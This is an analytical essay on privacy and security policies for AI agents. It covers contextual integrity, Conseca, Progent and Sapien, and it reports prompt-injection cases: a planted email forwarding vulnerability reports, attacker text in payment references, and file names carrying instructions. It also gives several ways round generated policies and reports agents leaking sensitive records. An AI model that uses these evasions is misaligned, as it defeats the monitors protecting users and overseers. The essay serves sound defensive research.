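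The logic is expressive, and Datta and others later used a more expressive successor to write out all of HIPAA's privacy rule and the corresponding parts of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Enforcement was harder, because a monitor that has to decide now can't check whether an institution will send a notice next week. Barth and colleagues therefore defined weak compliance, which requires an action to meet the policy's present requirements but allows it to create future ones that nobody can meet.

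Some conditions also have no mechanical test. Under HIPAA, a hospital may report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, but no log records whether the suspicion was real. Datta and colleagues treat purposes and beliefs as conditions that only a person can judge. Their auditing program assigns each basic statement the value true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the rest for later checking or for a human auditor. An agent's reference monitor can't wait for an answer as an audit can, because it has to allow or refuse each call before the call runs. If the value is unknown, the monitor must refuse, ask the user, or rely on a stand-in for the condition.

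Datta and colleagues' model also assumes that the sender labels each message with the types of information it contains. This fits agents badly. In Alice's case, an untrusted model writes the message, so it would be labelling its own disclosures. Even without deliberate mislabelling, a label could miss something. "Bob can't lift anything until March" contains no medical term, but the manager may well guess the reason. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) accept that AI inferences undermine rules based only on categories of data, but they reject the claim that AI can infer everything from anything. They recommend judging the type of information together with the people involved and the purpose.

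### From flows to actions

An agent can also do harm without sending information to anyone. If it deletes Bob's message, there is no recipient, so the five parameters don't fit. Tsai and Bagdasarian extend the idea to such actions. They argue that whether deletion is appropriate depends on what the email says, whether the user wants to erase sensitive mail or clear out rubbish, and whether the account is for work or private use. Similarly, booking a meeting over someone's lunch break may be acceptable before an urgent deadline but not for a casual catch-up. They describe their system, Conseca, as following the spirit of contextual integrity while enforcing appropriate actions as well as flows.

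The extension keeps the central claim that the same act can be right in one context and wrong in another, but it changes what "context" means. For Nissenbaum, a context is a sphere of social life with its own roles and purposes. For Tsai and Bagdasarian, it is all the information relevant to the user's request, such as usernames, file contents and the user's job description. *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6*, a project summary from the research network SoS-VO, describes the same difference: philosophers think of contexts as abstract spheres, while computer scientists think of them as concrete circumstances.

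The wider scope makes policies harder to write. A norm about a flow must specify five things, but there is no comparable list for actions in general. A good rule about deletion probably has to consider who owns the message, whether anyone else relies on it and whether a copy exists, while a rule about booking meetings would need different facts. The policy writer has to work out which facts matter for each tool.

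### How the two principles come apart

In the following cases, Alice has again asked the agent to respond to urgent work email.

| Permissions the agent holds | What it does | Least privilege | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read work mail, reply to colleagues | Gives the manager the new date | met | met |
| Read work mail, reply to colleagues, delete mail | Gives the manager the new date | violated | met |
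| Read work mail, reply to colleagues | Tells the manager about Bob's operation | met | violated |
| Read work mail, reply to colleagues, forward mail to anyone | Forwards Bob's message to a stranger | violated | violated |

Contextual integrity applies to the information flows that actually occur, whereas least privilege applies to what the agent could do, so an unused permission to delete already violates least privilege. Someone reading a log of the agent's messages might find that every flow was proper and still not learn that the agent could have emptied the mailbox.

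An agent with only the necessary permissions can still tell the manager about the operation, because the information came from a message it had to read and was sent in a call it had to make. The permission to reply specifies a function and perhaps a set of recipients, but the body of an email is free text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of disclosure when testing GPT-6 Astra. A member of a personnel department asked the agent to send an update about a job candidate, using material from email and shared documents. The agent found a sensitive background-check record and included it in its message to the hiring manager, who was the right person to receive an update. The 12 agents in their benchmark leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks.

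Keeping the sensitive material away from the agent would prevent this, but it often isn't practical. Bob's email, for example, mentioned both his absence and his operation. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* that useful and sensitive information are often entangled, and that an agent searching a user's files may receive whatever is relevant to the query, whether or not it is appropriate to share.

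Least privilege and contextual integrity can disagree even when permissions are fine-grained. A policy that allowed the agent to send only the new date would already exclude any mention of the operation. But Alice might ask the agent to tell her manager why Bob is away. The task then requires the disclosure, so least privilege allows it, but Bob's request for confidentiality still counts against it. The agent might also add that another colleague has offered to take over Bob's part. Least privilege excludes this because the manager's question didn't require it, but in most offices nobody would mind. Least privilege depends on what Alice's task needs, whereas contextual integrity also protects people who never gave the agent a task.

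### Where a policy writer would find the norms

According to Tsai and Bagdasarian, a generated policy is only as good as the generator's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires. Least privilege mostly requires knowing those actions. Contextual integrity requires knowing the norms, which nobody has written down in most settings.

Criado and Such (2015), in *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks*, note that Barth and colleagues' formalisation assumed explicit norms, well-known contexts and a definite role for each participant. Those assumptions are reasonable for a hospital or a bank. Criado and Such argue that on a social network the contexts are unclear, nobody defines the roles and the norms are implicit. A mailbox is between these cases. For example, Alice's manager may also be her friend, and a message about a colleague's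 illness could belong to either relationship.

A program can enforce norms reliably once it has them. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes a system for preventing data leaks and states that a correct implementation allows exactly those flows that adhere to the given norms. Like MiniScope's guarantee, this one depends on what the system is given. If the norms don't mention confidences between colleagues, the system allows the reply about Bob.

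*GoldCoin* (2024) takes its norms from legal texts because social expectations are subjective and hard to define. This makes the norms usable but leaves out many social expectations. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and similar organizations, so it wouldn't stop Alice from telling the whole office about Bob's operation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

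Groups also disagree about what is appropriate, and a benchmark can avoid this problem more easily than a policy can. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each proposed restriction from three points of view: a person who wants strict limits on disclosure, one who accepts whatever the task needs, and one who rarely minds. They kept a restriction only if all three agreed, and otherwise regenerated or removed it. The benchmark's answers are therefore fairly safe, although all three judgments came from a single model. A policy generator can't drop the contested cases, because when Alice's request raises one, the monitor has to either allow the call or refuse it.

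Finally, norms change. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a project description from SoS-VO, describes a classroom discussion board that blocks any information flow that violates educational norms. If those norms shift, for instance because large online courses become common, the board keeps enforcing the old ones. Writing a new policy for each task avoids some of this problem, but only if the model that writes it has learned the new norms.

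### Whether work on language models applies the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and found the applications inadequate. They judged the works against four tenets drawn from Nissenbaum: privacy is the appropriate flow of information, appropriate flows conform to norms, five parameters define a flow, and a further assessment decides whether the norms are legitimate. In their view, only one of the nine fully adopted even the first tenet. The others measured leaks of "private" data, compliance with a statute, or data minimisation (sharing as little as possible). Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, also find that research on human-computer interaction uses the theory mainly to identify appropriate flows and rarely uses the whole framework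 to evaluate them.

Data minimisation matters most for agents. One of the nine works, an earlier system that Bagdasarian helped to build, defines private information as data irrelevant to the task and gives the agent only the rest. This is close to least privilege for data. The system would keep Bob's operation out of a reply about dates, but if Alice asked the agent to explain his absence, the operation would become relevant and the system would have no ground for withholding it.

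Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't regard the existing work as worthless, and Lan and colleagues reply briefly that even partial adherence to the theory can make agents more trustworthy in practice. That seems right as far as it goes. An agent that stops sending medical histories to restaurants is an improvement, whatever its designers call the principle. The harder issue is what a good score shows. Lan and colleagues trained models on about 600 examples in which GPT-4 had written both the scenario and the lists of what the agent should and shouldn't share. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, a correctly formatted answer earned the reward:

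(share of A that appears in the answer) − (share of D that appears in the answer)

The reward therefore measures agreement with GPT-4's lists, with no separate check of the norms behind them. The trained models also leaked up to 40% less on PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations, so the lists evidently match human judgement to some extent. However, PrivacyLens is one of the nine works that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise. In their view, it treats breaches of written rules as breaches of privacy.

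## Generating a policy from the task before the agent starts

In Conseca, a system Tsai and Bagdasarian built around tasks like Alice's, a language model writes a policy for each request before the agent makes its first tool call. They write that a personal security expert would ideally do this. Since no expert could keep up with every request, they use "the next-best proxy", a language model that developers can adapt to understand user norms and security.

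Tsai and Bagdasarian argue for using a language model to write policies because the policy writer has to interpret each request in ordinary language and produce a new policy on the spot. Older systems for detecting abnormal behaviour avoid language models, but they need hand-written descriptions or labelled examples of good behaviour, and they work best on predictable events such as a program's requests to the operating system. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that any context-sensitive policy writer would work in theory, but they know of no other that scales to general agents.

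This is a good argument for using a model, but it only shows that a model is available more often than an expert. It doesn't show that the model's policies are good, or that it has the judgement people would want from an expert. Tsai and Bagdasarian list "Can we trust generated policies?" as an open question in the slides for their Conseca talk at the HotOS 2025 workshop.

### What goes in and what comes out

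The generator's prompt has four parts:

- the user's request;
- the documentation of the tools, including their functions and arguments;
- the trusted context, meaning information that the developer assumes an attacker can't alter;
- a few "golden" example policies, which show the model what its output should look like.

In the prototype, the trusted context consisted of the username, the date and time, email addresses, mail categories, and file and directory names. It did not include message bodies or file contents.

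For each tool function, the generator specifies whether the agent may call it during this task, what condition its arguments must meet, and a rationale in plain English. A policy for organising files might allow the delete command `rm` only on paths in the temporary directory, with the rationale that the agent should remove only temporary files. Conseca blocks any action the policy doesn't permit.

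The conditions are regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. `.*` stands for any run of characters and `\.` for a literal full stop. The prototype tests the conditions with Python's `re.search`, which succeeds if the pattern occurs anywhere in the text. A program can check such a condition in a fraction of a second, but generating the policy can take several seconds, so Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common contexts.

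### How Conseca checks a call

The developer adds two hooks to the agent's software. One calls the generator when a request arrives, and the other calls the enforcer, Conseca's reference monitor, whenever the agent proposes a command. The enforcer checks whether the policy allows the function, then matches each argument against its pattern. If everything passes, the command runs. Otherwise the enforcer returns a refusal with the rationale, which the software adds to the agent's prompt so the model can try something else. If its commands keep failing, the agent gives up after at most ten attempts.

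No model takes part in this check, so Tsai and Bagdasarian can guarantee that no tool call runs outside the current policy, provided that the request and the trusted context are sound, the generator and the enforcer are trustworthy, and the developer has connected them correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design implicitly assumes a safe generator, which undermines its guarantees. Tsai and Bagdasarian state that assumption explicitly, but the objection is right that much depends on it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes the enforcer as deterministic but the generated policy as non-deterministic, so Alice could make the same request twice and get two different policies, each strictly enforced.

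A commercial system based on this design replaces the deterministic check with a language model's judgment. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for company agents now uses the design as a semantic policy engine. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. A language model then judges every proposed tool call against those rules, the user's request and the conversation so far, without first translating the rules into a policy language. The model can consider whether a message is urgent, which a regular expression can't, but it can also make a different mistake on each call. If the conversation history includes tool results, an attacker's text can reach the model as well.

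### Why the generator doesn't read the mail

Conseca gives the policy generator only trusted context. If the generator could read Alice's inbox, a stranger's email might cause it to permit forwarding to any address. The agent itself still reads everything. Some other defences keep untrusted text from the model that plans the task, which requires redesigning the agent. Tsai and Bagdasarian isolate only the policy generator, so existing agents need few changes. Adding the email tool and part of the filesystem interface to their prototype took less than a day.

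The developer decides what context to trust, and the boundary is not obvious. An earlier version of *Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes trusted context as typically not under the direct control of arbitrary third parties. The later version describes it as typically not susceptible to potential attackers, which is stricter. File names can meet the first description but not the second. A stranger has no direct control over Alice's folders but can choose the name of an attachment. If the agent saves the attachment under that name, the generator will read the name on the next request. The prototype trusts file names, and one of its test tasks is to copy email attachments into folders.

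Email addresses carry a similar risk, because the format allows addresses long enough to contain instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a developer might still trust addresses from a monitored domain. The generator could then limit the agent to `myteam@work.com` instead of allowing everyone at `work.com`. More trusted context allows a tighter policy but gives an attacker more places to plant text. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, gives the generator only the request and the tool documentation.

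Isolating the generator makes its policy less precise, even for Alice's simple request. The generator doesn't know which messages are unread, who sent them or which are urgent, so it can't write a rule that names the people she needs to answer and has to permit some larger group. The problem is worse when the user delegates the task to a document, as in Tsai and Bagdasarian's example of carrying out the tasks requested in a manager's email. That email could ask for almost anything, so the policy would either block what the manager asked for or allow a great deal that nobody asked for, depending on how strict it is.

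### The policy for Alice's email

For the request to answer urgent work email, the paper prints a generated policy that forbids deletion and permits sending under three conditions.

| Argument | Condition | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | `re.search(r'alice', $1)` | The sender must be Alice, the current user |
| Recipient | `re.search(r'.*@work\.com', $2)` | The recipient must be one of the users in the work email list |
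| Subject | `re.search(r'.*urgent.*', $3)` | The subject must contain "urgent" |

The recipient pattern here matches the slides. The earlier version of the paper seems to have an extra `^`, which would mark the start of the address but make no difference to the addresses discussed below.

The ban on deletion fits both its rationale and the task, but the recipient condition is broader than its rationale, which limits the agent to listed colleagues. The pattern accepts any address at `work.com`, including company-wide mailing lists and departments Alice has never dealt with. It also has no marker for the end of the address, so it accepts outside addresses that contain `@work.com`, such as `eve@work.community`. Allowing these extra recipients violates least privilege, and sending Eve company information would also violate contextual integrity. Isolation can't explain the mistake, because the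 colleagues' addresses were in the trusted context and the generator could have listed them.

The same condition is too narrow in other ways. It blocks replies to urgent work email from a client at another company. In that case the rationale and the pattern match, but both are wrong for the task. The policy might also block replies to colleagues, because the paper's example send command identifies the sender and recipient as `alice` and `bob`, and `bob` doesn't contain `@work.com`.

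The subject condition uses the word "urgent" as a stand-in for urgency. It blocks a reply headed "Server down, please answer by noon", and also one headed "Re: URGENT" because the match is case-sensitive. Both are cases of under-permission. It also causes over-permission, since it accepts "Not urgent: lunch on Friday?" and would accept a subject containing "insurgents", which has "urgent" inside it.

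The agent also writes the subject line itself. After a refusal, it receives the rationale, that the subject must contain "urgent", and can add the word and try again. For an honest agent, this makes the under-permission less serious, though some subject lines will be odd. An agent under an attacker's influence can do the same. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues more generally that a compromised planner can work around Conseca's policies. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume a benevolent agent that an attacker can influence only through the context, but this assumption gives little protection once a planted instruction has worked.

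The sender condition is also loose, because it would accept an account named `malice`. This matters only if the mail system lets Alice's agent send from other accounts.

The most serious gap for contextual integrity is that the policy doesn't check the message body or attachments. A reply that tells the manager about Bob's operation passes all three tests if its subject contains "urgent". The rationale doesn't mention content either, so a reviewer who compared each condition with its rationale would miss the omission. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to make that comparison. The comparison would expose the faulty recipient pattern, but not the blocked client or the disclosure about Bob, because in those cases the rationale itself doesn't match the request.

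The slides show the same three conditions for a different request, to forward any unread email about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. That task needs only one recipient, but the policy allows everyone at `work.com`. The trusted context on the slides lists addresses and usernames but doesn't identify the engineer on call, so isolation may well be why the policy is too permissive.

### The prototype study

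Tsai and Bagdasarian ran Conseca on the same twenty tasks as the fixed policies, again five times each. The model that ran the agent also wrote the policies. The simulated machine had ten users, each with files and a mailbox.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 | no |
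| Restrictive (nothing that changes files or mail) | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca's average works out to 60 completed runs out of 100, and the permissive policy's to 61. Under both policies, the agent completed the same twelve tasks in most trials. Both policies stopped it from doing two tasks that the unrestricted agent could do, taking notes from emails with Bob and summarising email into a file. According to the paper, the policies refused steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the basic agent couldn't find another way. This is the problem of several plans again, since a policy built around one way of doing a task can block another.

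Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the description of the permissive policy. A policy that blocks only deletion shouldn't stop an agent from creating a file. It also shouldn't let the agent finish removing duplicate files, which the appendix marks as completed under that policy. The paper explains neither result, so the completion counts are best treated as approximate.

Six tasks failed under every policy and also with no policy. Four needed more than the limit of 100 commands, and two were too complex for the agent. One of the six was nearly the same as Alice's request but also required archiving the messages. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether a policy like the printed one lets an agent finish that task.

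In the security test, the planted email contained a request to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to `employee@work.com`. With Conseca, the agent couldn't forward them unless the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is an improvement on the permissive policy. For example, a policy generated for a request to sort email into categories doesn't need to permit sending.

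Yet the policy printed for Alice would apparently have allowed the forwarding. The address is at `work.com`, the agent could put "urgent" in the subject, and the paper's description of the email tool mentions no separate forwarding function that a policy could forbid. The policies in the test may have been stricter than the printed one. The test may also have used a different address. The slides describe the destination as unknown and label it "attacker", and the recipient pattern would block most outside addresses.

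Tsai and Bagdasarian call the prototype a proof of concept and the results preliminary. They say their hand-written tasks don't capture the full diversity of real use. A comprehensive evaluation would need data from real agent workloads, which researchers could then use to deliberately attack the system. A test with one planted email can't show how Conseca would perform against an attacker who knew how it worked and kept trying.

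### The two fundamental limitations

Tsai and Bagdasarian name two limitations as fundamental. One is that the policy depends on how well the generator understands preferences, norms and required actions. They expect better models and tuning on users' preferences and feedback to help. This seems plausible for errors like the recipient pattern, which a newer model might well avoid. They also suggest replacing regular expressions with a simpler language of conditions, which would make such errors less likely.

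The other limitation is that the generator receives only trusted context, so it can't predict actions that depend on what the agent will read. A better model doesn't remove this limitation, because the missing facts aren't in its input. For example, Bob's request for confidentiality is in an email that the generator isn't allowed to open, so the generator can't take it into account, however well it applies general office norms.

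Tsai and Bagdasarian propose widening the trusted context by asking the user or by sanitising what the tools return. For Alice, a filter might pass the generator only the sender addresses of unread messages, and the policy could then limit replies to those people. The filter would have to block addresses that contain instructions, and it would not help with Bob's request, which is in the body of his message. For high-risk actions such as unlocking a door, Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add hand-written policies or user confirmation.

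Even with a wider trusted context, Conseca would check each call without regard to the calls before it. A policy that permits one harmless reply to a colleague would therefore also permit the agent to send that reply a thousand times.

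## Policies that depend on what the agent has done and read

Suppose Alice asks her agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", an example from Tiffany and colleagues. The agent has to read her transactions with `list_transactions` and then send the refund with `send_money`. When the generator writes the policy, it has neither the recipient nor the amount, because both are in a transaction history that the agent hasn't read yet. A policy that only lists tools must therefore permit `send_money` for the whole task, with any amount and any recipient. It would stop the agent from emailing a stranger, but not from sending the stranger all of Alice's money. Conditions on arguments, like the patterns in Conseca, don't help because the generator has no name or amount to put in them.

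*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that typical rules in current defences check the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. In Progent, by contrast, a model rewrites the rules as results arrive, and in Sapien, the rules can refer to earlier calls and what they returned.

### Progent: new rules as results arrive

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a policy from rules about single tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. A call runs only if it matches an allow rule and no forbid rule. This design is close to Conseca's, but in Progent a language model can also propose a new policy after each tool call.

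The proposal takes two steps. In the first, the model receives the user's request, the tools and the agent's latest call, and decides whether the policy might need an update. It doesn't receive the result of the call, so text planted there can't influence this decision. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and the current policy and writes a candidate policy. This step exposes the model to untrusted text, so Progent compares the candidate with the current policy before using it.

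Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A candidate P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions to an approver, which can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

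A program can't compare these sets call by call, because an amount can be any number and a message can be any text. Progent therefore turns both policies into logic. For a tool t with arguments v, let Φ(P, t, v) be true if the conditions of at least one allow rule in P hold and those of no forbid rule do. The candidate is a narrowing if, for every tool t:

for all v: Φ(P′, t, v) → Φ(P, t, v)

Progent gives this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether formulas about numbers, text and other kinds of data can be true. The formula fails if P′ allows any call that P doesn't.

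In the refund task, the first policy might allow `send_money` with any arguments. Once the agent has read that Dana sent Alice $40, the model can restrict the rule to sending Dana $40. If the first policy instead allowed only `list_transactions`, adding the same rule would expand the policy. The model could propose the following four updates, where Eve is an attacker.

| Payments the current policy allows | Payments the candidate allows | Type of update | What Progent does |
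|---|---|---|---|
| any sum to anyone | $40 to Dana | narrowing | applies it |
| none | $40 to Dana | expansion | asks the approver |
| $40 to Dana | $40 to Eve | expansion | asks the approver |
| any sum to anyone | $900 to Eve | narrowing | applies it |

### What the solver comparison proves

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink between approved expansions. Progent ensures this by applying an update without approval only if the update passes the check. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything that the updating model writes.

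However, the solver only compares one policy with another and has no representation of the task. The last row of the table shows why this matters. Eve could plant text in a payment's reference line that leads the model to allow payments only to her, and the solver would correctly classify this as a narrowing. The update adds no permissions, but the first policy already allowed far too much. Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. That is true relative to the previous policy, but the remaining permissions may still be wrong for the task.

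The solver also cannot tell whether an expansion is justified. In the running example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email headed "TODOs for the week". The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and a model that follows it might propose permission to send email. Both proposals are expansions, and the approver has to work out which one serves the user.

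Progent's rules, like Conseca's, can't limit how often a call runs, so the agent could pay Dana $40 five times. An update could remove the rule after the first payment, but the model might never propose that update. Shi and colleagues give sending emails and writing files as examples of calls that need no update afterward, and a payment seems similar.

### How Progent did in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in tool results. AgentDojo has banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and ASB has ten kinds of agent. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. For AgentDojo, they added a fixed policy that allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as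 without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

In these main runs, the approver accepted every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to simulate a careless user, which makes the test harder. But it also means that the solver blocked no updates, whatever it found. The low attack rates are therefore evidence about the policies that GPT-4o wrote, not about monotonic confinement. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, since the attack rate on AgentDojo was already down to 2.5% with updates switched off.

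Refusing all expansions led to slightly fewer successful attacks than accepting them all. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow payments without restricting the recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would rarely have had to answer. Three attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy raised the success rate only marginally, even when every expansion was accepted.

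AgentDojo may overstate how well this kind of defence works, because its tasks are mostly predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as making a purchase on a website that asks the agent to log in partway through. Their tasks offer 33 tools on average and take about seven calls, compared with 20 tools and three or four calls in AgentDojo.

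| Agent's model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. Successful attacks remained rare, but that is easy to achieve when the agent can hardly do anything. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that the errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful one. Progent's treatment of updates may contribute to this, since an update that mistakenly narrows permissions takes effect automatically, but undoing it counts as an expansion. Li and colleagues cite Progent under an earlier title, so they may have tested an older version.

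The extra model calls are another drawback. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent, run with a small open model, needed about 15 times as many calls per task. The study comes from a security company and has not been peer reviewed.

### Sapien: one policy for the whole sequence

Sapien's generator writes the policy before the agent starts, but it can handle the unknown recipient by writing a condition about data that the agent will read later.

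The policy is an extended regular expression that describes sequences of tool calls instead of text. The enforcer permits a call only if the calls so far, plus this one, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy describes. The main elements are:

- `a . b` for call a followed by call b;
- `a + b` for either of them;
- `a*` for any number of calls to a;
- `a || b` for both parts, with their steps interleaved in any order;
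- `a@x` for a call whose arguments and result Sapien stores as x;
- `PREDICATE(p)` for an argument that must pass the Python function p;
- `defer(g)` for a part of the policy that the generator will write during the run.

Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy in words. In their notation it could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
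           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def is_sender(value):
    return any(t.sender == value for t in last_week(history.result))

def is_amount(value):
    return any(t.amount == value for t in last_week(history.result))
```

Here `last_week` stands for a function that selects the payments Alice received in the past week. An attacker who can write to the transaction history can change the data these functions test, but not the functions themselves.

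Sapien compiles the policy into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with labelled transitions between them. The automaton for the refund has three states, and the agent starts in q0. A call to `list_transactions` moves it from q0 to q1, and a call to `send_money` that passes both functions moves it from q1 to q2. The enforcer tracks the current state and the stored data. Suppose the history shows one incoming payment from last week, $40 from Dana.

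| Proposed call | Enforcer's decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana $40 | refuses, because q0 has no transition for a payment | q0, nothing stored |
| List transactions | permits | q1, history stored |
| Pay Eve $40 | refuses, because `is_sender` returns false | q1, history stored |
| Pay Dana $40 | permits | q2, history stored |
| Pay Dana $40 again | refuses, because q2 has no further transitions | q2, history stored |

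After refusing the payment to Eve, the enforcer shows the agent which argument failed and the source code of `is_sender`, so that the agent can correct the call. The last row shows that the agent may pay Dana only once, a limit that neither Conseca nor a single Progent rule can express.

The policy above has a flaw. Suppose Alice received $900 from Dana last week and $1 from Eve. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that when a request is ambiguous, Sapien permits every action that fits it, so the agent could refund either person. But the policy also permits a payment of $900 to Eve. In Sapien, each function receives only the value of its own argument, so one accepts Eve because she sent Alice money, and the other accepts $900 because Alice received that amount. An attacker could therefore become eligible for a $900 payment by sending Alice $1. A more careful generator would have both functions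 select the same payment, or reject all payments if there were several senders.

Longer policies can put the enforcer in more than one state at once. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to a question from Bob, in either order. Both tasks begin with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either task, so the enforcer keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored data. When the agent later tries to forward a message, the enforcer drops any possibility in which the stored search result doesn't contain the Acme invoice.

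*VIGIL* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties that an automaton can recognise. A safety property is, roughly, a requirement that something bad never happens. Sapien can ensure that Eve never gets the refund, but it cannot ensure that Dana does, because a hijacked agent can stop working. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that also refuses to let the agent end its run while the task is incomplete. MENTOR builds its rules about the order of calls once, from a written manual, and reuses them for every task.

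### When the user delegates the task to a page

Conseca's generator has to guess when a request leaves the task to a document. Tiffany and colleagues use the example "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". Sapien's generator can put off most of the policy until the agent has fetched the page:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first the agent can only fetch this page. After that, `gen_todo` combines the page's text with an instruction to do the tasks on it, and the generator writes a policy for that instruction. Sapien then replaces `defer(gen_todo)` with the new policy. If the page asks for the Acme invoice to go to accounting and for a colleague to get a summary of a file, the new policy permits at most two calls that change anything, one to forward a message and one to send an email, each to a fixed recipient.

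The generator now reads text from outside, which Conseca was designed to prevent. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the specification to the page, as if its text had been part of the request. An attacker who can edit the list also doesn't need prompt injection, because he can add a task.

This defence is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but many sources have more than one author. A user who asks an agent to follow a shared document probably means to delegate to the colleague who wrote it, not to everyone who can comment on it. `defer` gives the generator the whole text without separating the colleague's writing from the comments. Progent's TODO email raises the same problem, but there the new permissions count as an expansion, so a person can inspect them before they take effect. Sapien in effect treats the original request as advance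 approval of whatever the page turns out to require. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for this class of defences to be tasks in which untrusted content must drive an action, and write that there is no principled account of which of these tasks can be secured.

### Yes/no questions to a model

A Python function can check that an email goes to a particular address, but not whether the email faithfully summarizes a file. For such conditions, the generator can write a function that calls `verify_with_ai`, which asks a language model a yes/no question. The model receives only what it needs to answer, such as the file and the proposed email, not the whole run.

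The file may contain planted instructions, and the model may follow them, but the model's answer can only add a restriction. If it wrongly accepts a summary, the agent can still send only one email, and only to the address that the policy fixes. Google's semantic policy engine gives a model more influence, because there the check is the model's judgment.

### Testing the policies against a hijacked agent

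Most tests of defences, including Progent's, measure how often the agent carries out a planted instruction, so the result depends partly on how susceptible the agent's model is to the attack. To isolate the policy's contribution, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They then asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

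They also assumed that every `verify_with_ai` question gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a deferred policy permits everything if its source contains text from the attacker. They trusted the tools, which have to behave as documented; the enforcer, which the agent can't bypass; and the generator, as long as it reads no malicious text. Sapien thus relies on an informal assumption that the generated policy reflects what the user wants.

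For AgentDojo, the researchers paired every task with every attack goal in the same group, which gave 949 attack instances. They also used Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote 212, aimed at the tools and data that each task needs. A program first ruled out attacks that required a tool the policy forbade. On AgentDojo, another check replayed the benchmark's own attack sequence. A model then searched for any other sequence that the policy would permit, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

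The table compares the share of attacks ruled out by Sapien with the share ruled out by a list of permitted tools that the same model generated for each task.

| Attack instances | Model | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, 949 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
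| Toolathlon, all 212 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

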